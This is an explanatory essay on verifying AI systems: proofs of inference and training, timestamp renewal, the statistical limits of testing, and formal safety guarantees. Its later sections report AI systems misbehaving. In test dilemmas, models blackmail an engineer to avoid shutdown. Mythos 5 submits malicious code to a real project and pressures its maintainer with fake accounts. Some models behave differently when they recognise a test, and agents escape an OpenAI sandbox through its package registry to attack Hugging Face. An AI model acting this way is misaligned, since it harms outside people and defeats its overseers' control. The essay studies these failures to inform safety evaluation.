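For functions such as exponentials, the proof uses a table of allowed input–output pairs and counts how often the model used each pair. A 16,384-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 700 billion lookups (a token is a word or part of a word). The counts are also modulo p, so a false pair that appeared exactly p times would be counted as zero. To prevent this, Sable counts lookups in batches smaller than p.

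If a verifier picks t, they have to take part while the provider builds the proof. To let anyone check the proof later, the provider instead computes t by hashing everything sent so far. The security analysis treats this hash function as a random oracle, and SWIFFT's designers never claimed that SWIFFT behaves like one. A system with lattice commitments therefore still needs a conventional hash function for this step.

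### What the proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems are much faster. The table's figures for zkLLM and the commercial system Attestable come from Xia and colleagues, and those for the other two systems come from Solberg.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds | Under 0.2 MB |
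| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 0.019 seconds | 5–8 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 seconds | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 0.009 seconds | 19 MB |

Part of the improvement comes from faster graphics cards. FlashProve also benefits from a model that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. For a 4,096-token request, proving takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6 cents in computing, and verification takes 19 seconds on one processor core. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a standard deployment takes to process the prompt, so the two overheads have different baselines.

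The two systems also prove different statements. Sable covers every token of a reply, the random sampling, and the decision to stop. By default, FlashProve covers only one token, the most likely next token. An optional setting covers a whole reply but checks it less strictly, and a reply the provider cut short still passes.

FlashProve's proofs, however, are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing about the weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model.

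Xia and colleagues tested the effect of replacing an elliptic-curve commitment with a hash-based one. On one block of a language model, the proof became about seven times larger, but proving time fell by a third and verification time by about 60%. The switch also changed the underlying arithmetic, so the commitment may not explain the whole difference.

Agents work through a task in many steps, so they need longer proofs. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and verified the proof in 0.28 seconds.

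Checking only a sample of the computation takes less work. Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's ordinary software unchanged and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation were done correctly. If half the pieces are bad, 105 random samples miss them all with probability 2^−105. Even a provider who makes 2^64 attempts succeeds with probability at most 2^−41. But at this default setting, a provider can replace just under half the tokens of every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit from half to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

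*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to the value of every neuron, and the verifier checks one random path from the output back to the input. Checking isolated neurons would not work, because substituted models tend to differ from the original only in the late layers.

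The security of this method depends on the conjecture that nobody can forge a record in which most paths look right. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging one and all failed, but the conjecture has had far less scrutiny than standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Proofs about training

Training is harder to prove than a single reply because it repeats a larger computation many times. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

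Proving is easier when a developer fine-tunes only a small add-on to an existing model. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step for its smaller setting, or about two days for 10,000 steps. A laptop can check the combined proof for all 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds.

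Other systems focus on the data. In ZkAudit, the developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. As the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, auditors can later ask questions about either and get answers with proofs. *ZKPROV* (2025) saves computation by linking a model to authorised datasets without proving every training step.

Liang and colleagues' method verifies a finished model's test score and does not cover training. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot train the model on them. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights. The estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, based on adding up separate benchmarks on artificial inputs rather than timing a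 complete proof. The commitment relies on discrete logarithms, so a large quantum computer could break it.

Nobody has yet produced a cryptographic proof of a full training run of a leading model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to do it. The developer commits to the data, the architecture and the starting weights, publishes hashes of intermediate results during training, and later proves that it correctly carried out steps that an auditor picks at random. The paper estimates that this would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training, whereas an earlier estimate was that proving the whole run would multiply the cost by about 500,000. It also lists thirteen open problems.

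Hashes alone would not be enough, because a developer could publish a consistent set for a run that never took place. Under the proposal, auditors therefore attach their own devices to the network to record traffic between the computers. Even this cannot rule out that the developer trained another model elsewhere.

### If the assumption fails in year 20

Suppose a provider proves in 2026 that a certain model gave a certain reply, and the assumption behind the proof fails in 2046. The table shows what people could still rely on in 2056.

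| Evidence | Value in 2056 |
|---|---|
| A 2026 proof with properly renewed timestamps | Still good, because nobody could have forged it in 2026 |
| A 2026 proof without a timestamp | None, because someone could have forged it after 2046 |
| A new proof made by the old method | None |
| A new claim about the model committed in 2026 | Good if the provider committed to the same weights again, by a stronger method, before 2046 |

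How the hash function fails determines whether a provider can swap the weights behind an old commitment. If attackers can only find collisions between inputs they choose, a hash of weights from 2026 is still binding, because a swap requires a second input that matches an existing hash.

An Ajtai commitment is more fragile. Anyone who can find a short nonzero vector that the table maps to zero can add it to the committed weights without changing the commitment. If the sums are still small enough, they are a second valid set of weights.

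Timestamps cannot restore secrecy after a cryptographic assumption fails. If a proof relied on that assumption to hide the model's weights, anyone who kept a copy of the proof may be able to learn about the weights.

A timestamp is a statement, usually signed by a trusted service, that data with a certain hash existed on a certain date. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamps in a chain of hashes, so that even the service could not backdate one. They and Dave Bayer soon described how to renew timestamps before the underlying methods become insecure.

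*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), published as RFC 4998, is an internet standard for renewal, aimed at archives that must keep signed documents for thirty years or more. If only the signature method is weakening, the archive obtains a new timestamp that covers the old one. If the hash function is weakening, the archive must also read all the original files and hash them again.

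For the 2026 proof, renewal could go as follows:

1. **2026:** The provider hashes the weights, prompt, reply and proof with SHA-256, and a timestamp service signs the result.
2. **2034:** Quantum computers begin to threaten the service's signature method. The archive gets a timestamp with a newer signature, which covers the first timestamp.
3. **2044:** Researchers find weaknesses in SHA-256. The archive hashes all the files and both timestamps with a newer function and gets a third timestamp.
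4. **2046:** Someone finds a practical way to forge SHA-256 hashes and the proofs that depend on them.

A court in 2056 can check the timestamps from newest to oldest. The third shows that the files and earlier timestamps existed in 2044, while SHA-256 was still secure. The second shows that the first existed in 2034, before anyone could forge the first timestamp's signature. The first shows that the proof existed in 2026. If the archive had waited until 2047 to add the third timestamp, that timestamp would show only that the files existed then, and they could already have been forgeries.

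Renewal takes little compute because nobody has to repeat the original proof. A 400-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up about 200 gigabytes, which a computer can hash in a few minutes at a gigabyte per second.

It is hard to know when to renew timestamps. Gondrom and colleagues give sample expiry dates, including 2010 for the hash function SHA-1. Researchers published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, so an archive that renewed by the 2010 date would have done so seven years before the collision was published. SIKE's users would have had no such warning. Renewal must also come before the first attack, which may stay secret for years. An archive can reduce this risk by keeping parallel timestamps that use different hash functions.

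Timestamps do not help against a flaw that someone could already exploit in 2026. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that its protocol is secure, but only tested the programs that implement it.

### Relying on someone else's evaluation

A perfect proof that a given model ran is no evidence that its output was safe, as the backdoored tax model shows. Liang and colleagues write that their certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety".

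Defenders of such proofs reply that proving which model ran lets people rely on an evaluation of that model. Anchuri and colleagues give the example of a provider that shows auditors an unbiased model and serves a biased one to users. If the auditors publish the commitment to the model they tested, each user can check that a response came from that model. Anthropic also suggests that the proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

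This is a good reply, but matching weights are not enough. The same model can behave differently under different hidden instructions, so Song's commitment also covers those instructions and the rule for choosing words.

The safety tests and the proof also have to use the same arithmetic. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but this does not show that they refuse the same dangerous requests. Auditors would therefore have to run their safety tests on the integer version. Users would then know that they have the model that passed, though it could still behave dangerously in ways too rare to appear in the tests.

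## Experiments on whether good average behaviour covers rare cases

AI developers would like a counterpart of Ajtai's theorem for trained models, so that good behaviour on a random sample of inputs would guarantee good behaviour on all of them. Random self-reducibility gives this guarantee for linear functions and a few other simple classes. Nobody has such a theorem for language models, so the evidence comes from statistics and experiments.

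### What clean tests can show

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p = 3/N. So after N tests without a failure, you can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N. For 1,000 tests, that bound is 0.3%.

A service that people use 10 million times a day for 20 years is used 7.3 × 10^10 times. To expect fewer than one failure, you need a failure rate below about 1.4 × 10^−11. Showing this takes about 2.2 × 10^11 clean tests from the same distribution as the real uses. That is three tests for every real use, so testing would take more computation than running the service for its whole life. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the 20 years is 63%. Lowering that chance to 1% would take about 100 times as many tests.

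The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Such a system runs for about 10^10 hours on average before it fails, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The wait is shorter for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. Testers can't get this speedup with a language model that answers millions of prompts a day.

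Developers usually repair each bug they find, which lowers the failure rate, but the rarest bugs can take too long to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

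*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, by Littlewood, also concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated in 1993 that if the only evidence is that a system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is about 50%. The crude forecast for hardness assumptions gives the same figure. For a 99% chance of 20 more years without a failure, the system would already have to have run for 1,980 years without one.

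These limits apply to the evidence, so a model may be much safer than any test record could show. They also assume the best case for testing, in which future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad play

KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

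In the best-known attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a closed loop of its own stones, then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo fails to defend the loop until it is too late to save it. Strong players have little reason to play this way, so ordinary games almost never test the weakness. Human experts can learn the attack and win consistently without a computer's help. The attack also beats other superhuman Go programs without further training.

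Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- They trained the program on hand-made positions that contained the attack.
- They trained attackers and defenders in turn, over many rounds.
- They replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design.

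Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

Go should be one of the easier domains in which to make a program robust. The rules are exact, the program trains against an opponent from the start, and a lost game is as easy to recognise as a hash collision. But we have no reason to think that a winning attack is hard to find, and an attacker needs to find only one, because it will work against every copy of the program. These results do not prove that every Go program has such a weakness, but they show that a program with an excellent average record can still lose almost every game to the right opponent.

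### Certified robustness

Some image classifiers have a worst-case guarantee derived from their average behaviour. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the change still overlap heavily, so a label that wins by a wide margin on the original picture must also win on the changed one.

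Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the label can survive. The label stays the same for any change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 84% and p_B = 16%, R is about 0.5.

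On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at R = 0.5, meaning that for 49% of the test pictures, the label was correct and no change shorter than 0.5 could alter it. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the figure to 71% by using a second model to remove the noise before classification.

A change of length 0.5 is small. It lets an attacker change one colour value in one pixel by half its range, or every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by a third of one brightness step out of 255. A sticker on a road sign would usually be far outside this limit.

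Larger guarantees soon require far more noisy copies. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the 3/N rule puts the share of other labels below 0.003%, which gives an R of about 4σ. A million copies raise this only to about 4.5σ. Wider noise also increases R, but it obscures the picture.

SWIFFT's proof uses Gaussian noise wide enough to make all lattices look alike, so its conclusion covers every lattice. If noise made all photographs look alike, a classifier could not tell them apart, so smoothing can guarantee only that the label stays the same under small changes to each picture, whether or not that label is correct.

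### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that produced a safe answer in testing may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each test prompt and use the highest values to predict the risk of harmful answers across many more prompts.

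They found that as the number of prompts grows, the most dangerous prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer tends to rise in a regular way. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer with probability 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 does so with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps doing so with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although nobody may have seen one during testing. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities after taking logarithms twice.

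The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts per substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both from before safety training. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

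The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the measurements. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten result, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these misses must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

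Jones and colleagues also tested whether the instructions a business gives a model could lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. Their forecasts of how common such instructions would be were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 12,000. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has a real task.

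The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample. Forecasting the 7.3 × 10^10 uses in the earlier example from a sample of 1,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of 73 million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work well beyond the range they tested, but nobody can check this before deployment. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution.

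Other researchers try to measure small probabilities directly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, from February 2026, adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to score probability estimates for harmful outputs that occur with probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. One common approach divides the path to a failure into stages. If the path has four stages, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being reached from the one before, the failure has a probability of 10^−8, which a few thousand samples per stage can estimate. Sampling without stages would need about 100 million runs to see the failure once.

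This works only if some signal shows that an unfinished answer is moving towards the failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, take the signal from the model's internal activity and sample more from the more dangerous unfinished answers. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling. The estimate would still miss failures that arrive without warning and failures that nobody had thought to define.

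*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for prompts outside the measured sample. The data were 309 harmful requests, each worded 25 ways. A random 30% of the 7,725 prompts served as the test set, and the rest stood in for deployment. With a split like this, nearly every request has wordings in both groups, so the result is good evidence about new wordings but weak evidence about new kinds of request.

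### Whether alignment training carries over to new situations

Alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, can cover only a small share of the situations the model will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far the effects of this training extend. Their tests place a model in fictional dilemmas where misconduct would help it reach its goal. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

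The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. The table gives the average rate of misconduct on the three tests.

| Training data | Size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
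| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last dataset, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the examples look unlike the tests. They still worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. The misconduct rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

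The methods differed more clearly in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its released models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

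Training on cases like the test lowers the misconduct rate on the test, but the test is then no longer a fair sample of the model's behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also lowered the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired results.

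Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining* that examples alone do not determine what a model learns. They trained models first on documents about the values the models should have, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models that saw identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. Someone who inspected only the examples could not tell which values a model would apply in a new situation.

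Other evidence about training against tests is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, with each agent working on several safety tests at once. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. So training against tests can improve behaviour beyond those tests, at least when the problem is well understood and the tests are varied.

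That is still far from a guarantee for every input. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail test does not guarantee that the model is safe in other situations.

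### Models that act against their own stated judgement

Asking a model what it would do is an easy way to test it, but its answers may not match what it does. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

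In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed this run in a simulation to test whether better information would have stopped the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

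With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Even 25 runs without an attack would not have ruled out attacks in later runs, since a true attack rate of 11% would produce that result about 5% of the time.

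Of the seven models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in cases where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lack the training details needed to confirm this. If they are right, even a thousand good answers to direct questions about ethics would not be a representative sample of a model's behaviour on such tasks.

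They also ran eight models through 100 different simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
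| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so its zero might not hold if attacks became easier. Opus 5.5 usually gave the right reason for stopping, but the newer Anthropic models also recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

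The simulation may also have raised some rates. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might have acted differently in a real exercise. If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, whether this raises or lowers the measured rate, it undermines the 3/N rule, because more tests of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

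### Nobody draws an AI system's future inputs

Cryptographers make the random draw that their proofs rely on, and SWIFFT's theorem then covers any inputs chosen by an attacker with feasible computing power. Users, attackers and other programs choose an AI system's future inputs, often in response to what the system did before, so nobody draws those inputs at random. This sampling gap would remain even if testing were free.

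A failure rate depends heavily on which situations are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts. All four occurred in exercises from a single partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In AISI's exercise, where internet access was deliberate, the rate of unsanctioned actions was 21%. The models and the types of misconduct differ, so the two rates do not measure the same thing. But nobody could have predicted the 21% rate from the average over 481 million transcripts alone.

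The failures were also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts that it thought might involve internet access, but this search missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The 3/N rule assumes that testers notice every failure in their sample.

Testing can in principle allow for a limited change in the inputs. If no input is more than K times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in testing. With K = 1,000, the 20-year example would need about 2.2 × 10^14 failure-free tests instead of 2.2 × 10^11. An attacker can exceed any such limit by repeating a prompt that random testing would almost never produce, and a successful prompt shared online can become common within a day.

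Long periods make this worse. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes a constant chance of failure per input, and they point out that testing becomes even harder if that chance changes. Developers also replace their models. If a developer released a new model every six months, the 20-year service would use 40 models, and tests of one model would not count as evidence about the next without an argument that the two behave alike.

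Randomised smoothing avoids the sampling gap because the designer adds the noise and therefore knows its distribution exactly. The method for repairing linear models avoids the gap in the same way, by generating its own random queries. Both methods need a mathematical link between the random points and the input that matters, and nobody has found such a link for a language model's conduct over a long task.

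Developers can sample the inputs a model receives after release. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live use by tracking how close the most dangerous recent prompts come to producing a harmful answer. This would reveal gradual changes that tests before release cannot detect. Each forecast would still depend on the next prompts resembling recent ones, so a new kind of attack could succeed before the forecast changed.

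## Formal guarantees and safety cases for AI

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester would think to try. Some researchers therefore want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe before using them. In support, Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

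### World models, specifications and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a numerical safety guarantee made from three components: a safety specification, a world model, and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence others can check that the system's effects in the world model are acceptable under the specification.

How hard it is to supply these components depends on the task. For an AI system that translates programs from one language to another, the specification is that the new program behaves the same as the old one and has none of the security flaws on a given list. The world model only has to cover the program's inputs and the attacker's abilities, whereas for a system that diagnoses patients, it has to describe the human body.

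Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests and automated searches for bad inputs reach levels 1 to 5. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every input if it ran forever. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a formula gives the share of cases the search has covered after a given time. Level 9 requires a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. An estimate also meets the definition of guaranteed safe AI if it is certain to approach the right limit as the verifier gets more computing time. Such a guarantee, like SWIFFT's asymptotic theorem, may give no useful figure for any finite amount of computing time.

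World models are rated on a separate scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. At level 5, the system needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. SWIFFT's guarantee fits level 5, but a claim about harm to people can't.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably Safe Systems*, calling proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", where AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In their plan, powerful software would come with a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware would run only software that has one. They expect that this software will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead help discover useful methods, which AI tools would rewrite as ordinary programs with proofs.

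Tegmark and Omohundro mainly argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is true, but a proof rules something out only as the proof defines it. As an example of poor security, they mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A valid proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would not have kept out anyone who guessed it.

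### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's page on it. Its goals in 2024 were to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

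Fast progress in AI changed both plans. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that it stopped the programme's machine-learning track because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. It moved the track's £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan from May 2026, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Ammann had by then replaced David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, as director. ARIA has cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and now puts cybersecurity first. The programme will end in late 2027.

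Software is a sensible place to start because proofs have already worked there. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme that put verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The components, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The effort of writing such proofs has historically grown too fast with the size of the software, and ARIA hopes that AI can change this. Ammann expects people to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions, since they must still trust these even when they have a proof.

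### Why testing cannot prove safety

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand. The agents got out through the package registry, a service for downloading software and the only component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers.

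*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses this breach to distinguish two types of statement. "Some input lets an agent escape" is a Σ₁ statement, which a single example can prove, whereas "no input lets an agent escape" is a Π₁ statement, which concerns every input. An attacker therefore needs only one working exploit, while the defender has to rule out all of them. "This theorem has a proof" is also a Σ₁ statement, so once a checker has accepted a proof written by an AI system, mathematicians can rely on it however the system found it.

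Kang and Kim count a statement as assured only when someone has formally proved it in a system of axioms chosen beforehand. By this definition, assurance has no degrees. Passing a test assures the result only for the input tested, so no set of tests can establish safety unless it covers every case.

Kang and Kim's definition is so strict that tests that find no failures do not satisfy it, even though they can support a limit on the failure rate. SWIFFT does not satisfy it either, because the claim that it has no collisions is false. A reduction supports the weaker claim that nobody can feasibly find a collision, but does not prove it. Neither of Kang and Kim's two categories covers a claim that is supported but unproven.

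### What undecidability leaves possible

Kang and Kim show that safety, like the halting problem, is undecidable. For a broad class of specifications, no procedure can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe.

The impossibility argument is itself a reduction. Given any program M and a program Q known to be unsafe, one can build a new program that first runs a harmless simulation of M and then, if M stops, runs Q. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops. A perfect safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

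Better AI does not remove this limit. Suppose an AI system proposes possible exploits, a computer tries each one, and the search stops after some computable number of attempts. Kang and Kim prove that this procedure will wrongly pass infinitely many unsafe programs, however well the AI system chooses its proposals. A better system finds more exploits in the same number of attempts, but a failed search still doesn't show that no exploit exists.

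People can still prove that a particular program is safe. Suppose a program keeps an account balance that must never fall below zero. The balance starts at zero, deposits only increase it, and the program refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance. You can check each of these facts by reading the code. Together they show that the balance stays at zero or above after any number of transactions. Logicians use the term "invariant" for a property that every step preserves, and most proofs about software rely on one.

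In practice, only a proof can cover every possible state of a real computer. Memory is finite, so a defender could in principle check each state, but a single kilobyte has about 10^2466 possible states.

### Four conditions for a useful proof

Even with a proof, Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before anyone can conclude that the deployed system is safe:

1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs. In 2026 the developers of Lean fixed four flaws in the core of their checker. An OpenAI agent had turned one of these into two ways of proving a false statement.
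2. The axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict each other. Inconsistent axioms can prove anything.
3. The formal definition of safety matches what people mean by safety.
4. The mathematical model includes everything that the deployed system can do.

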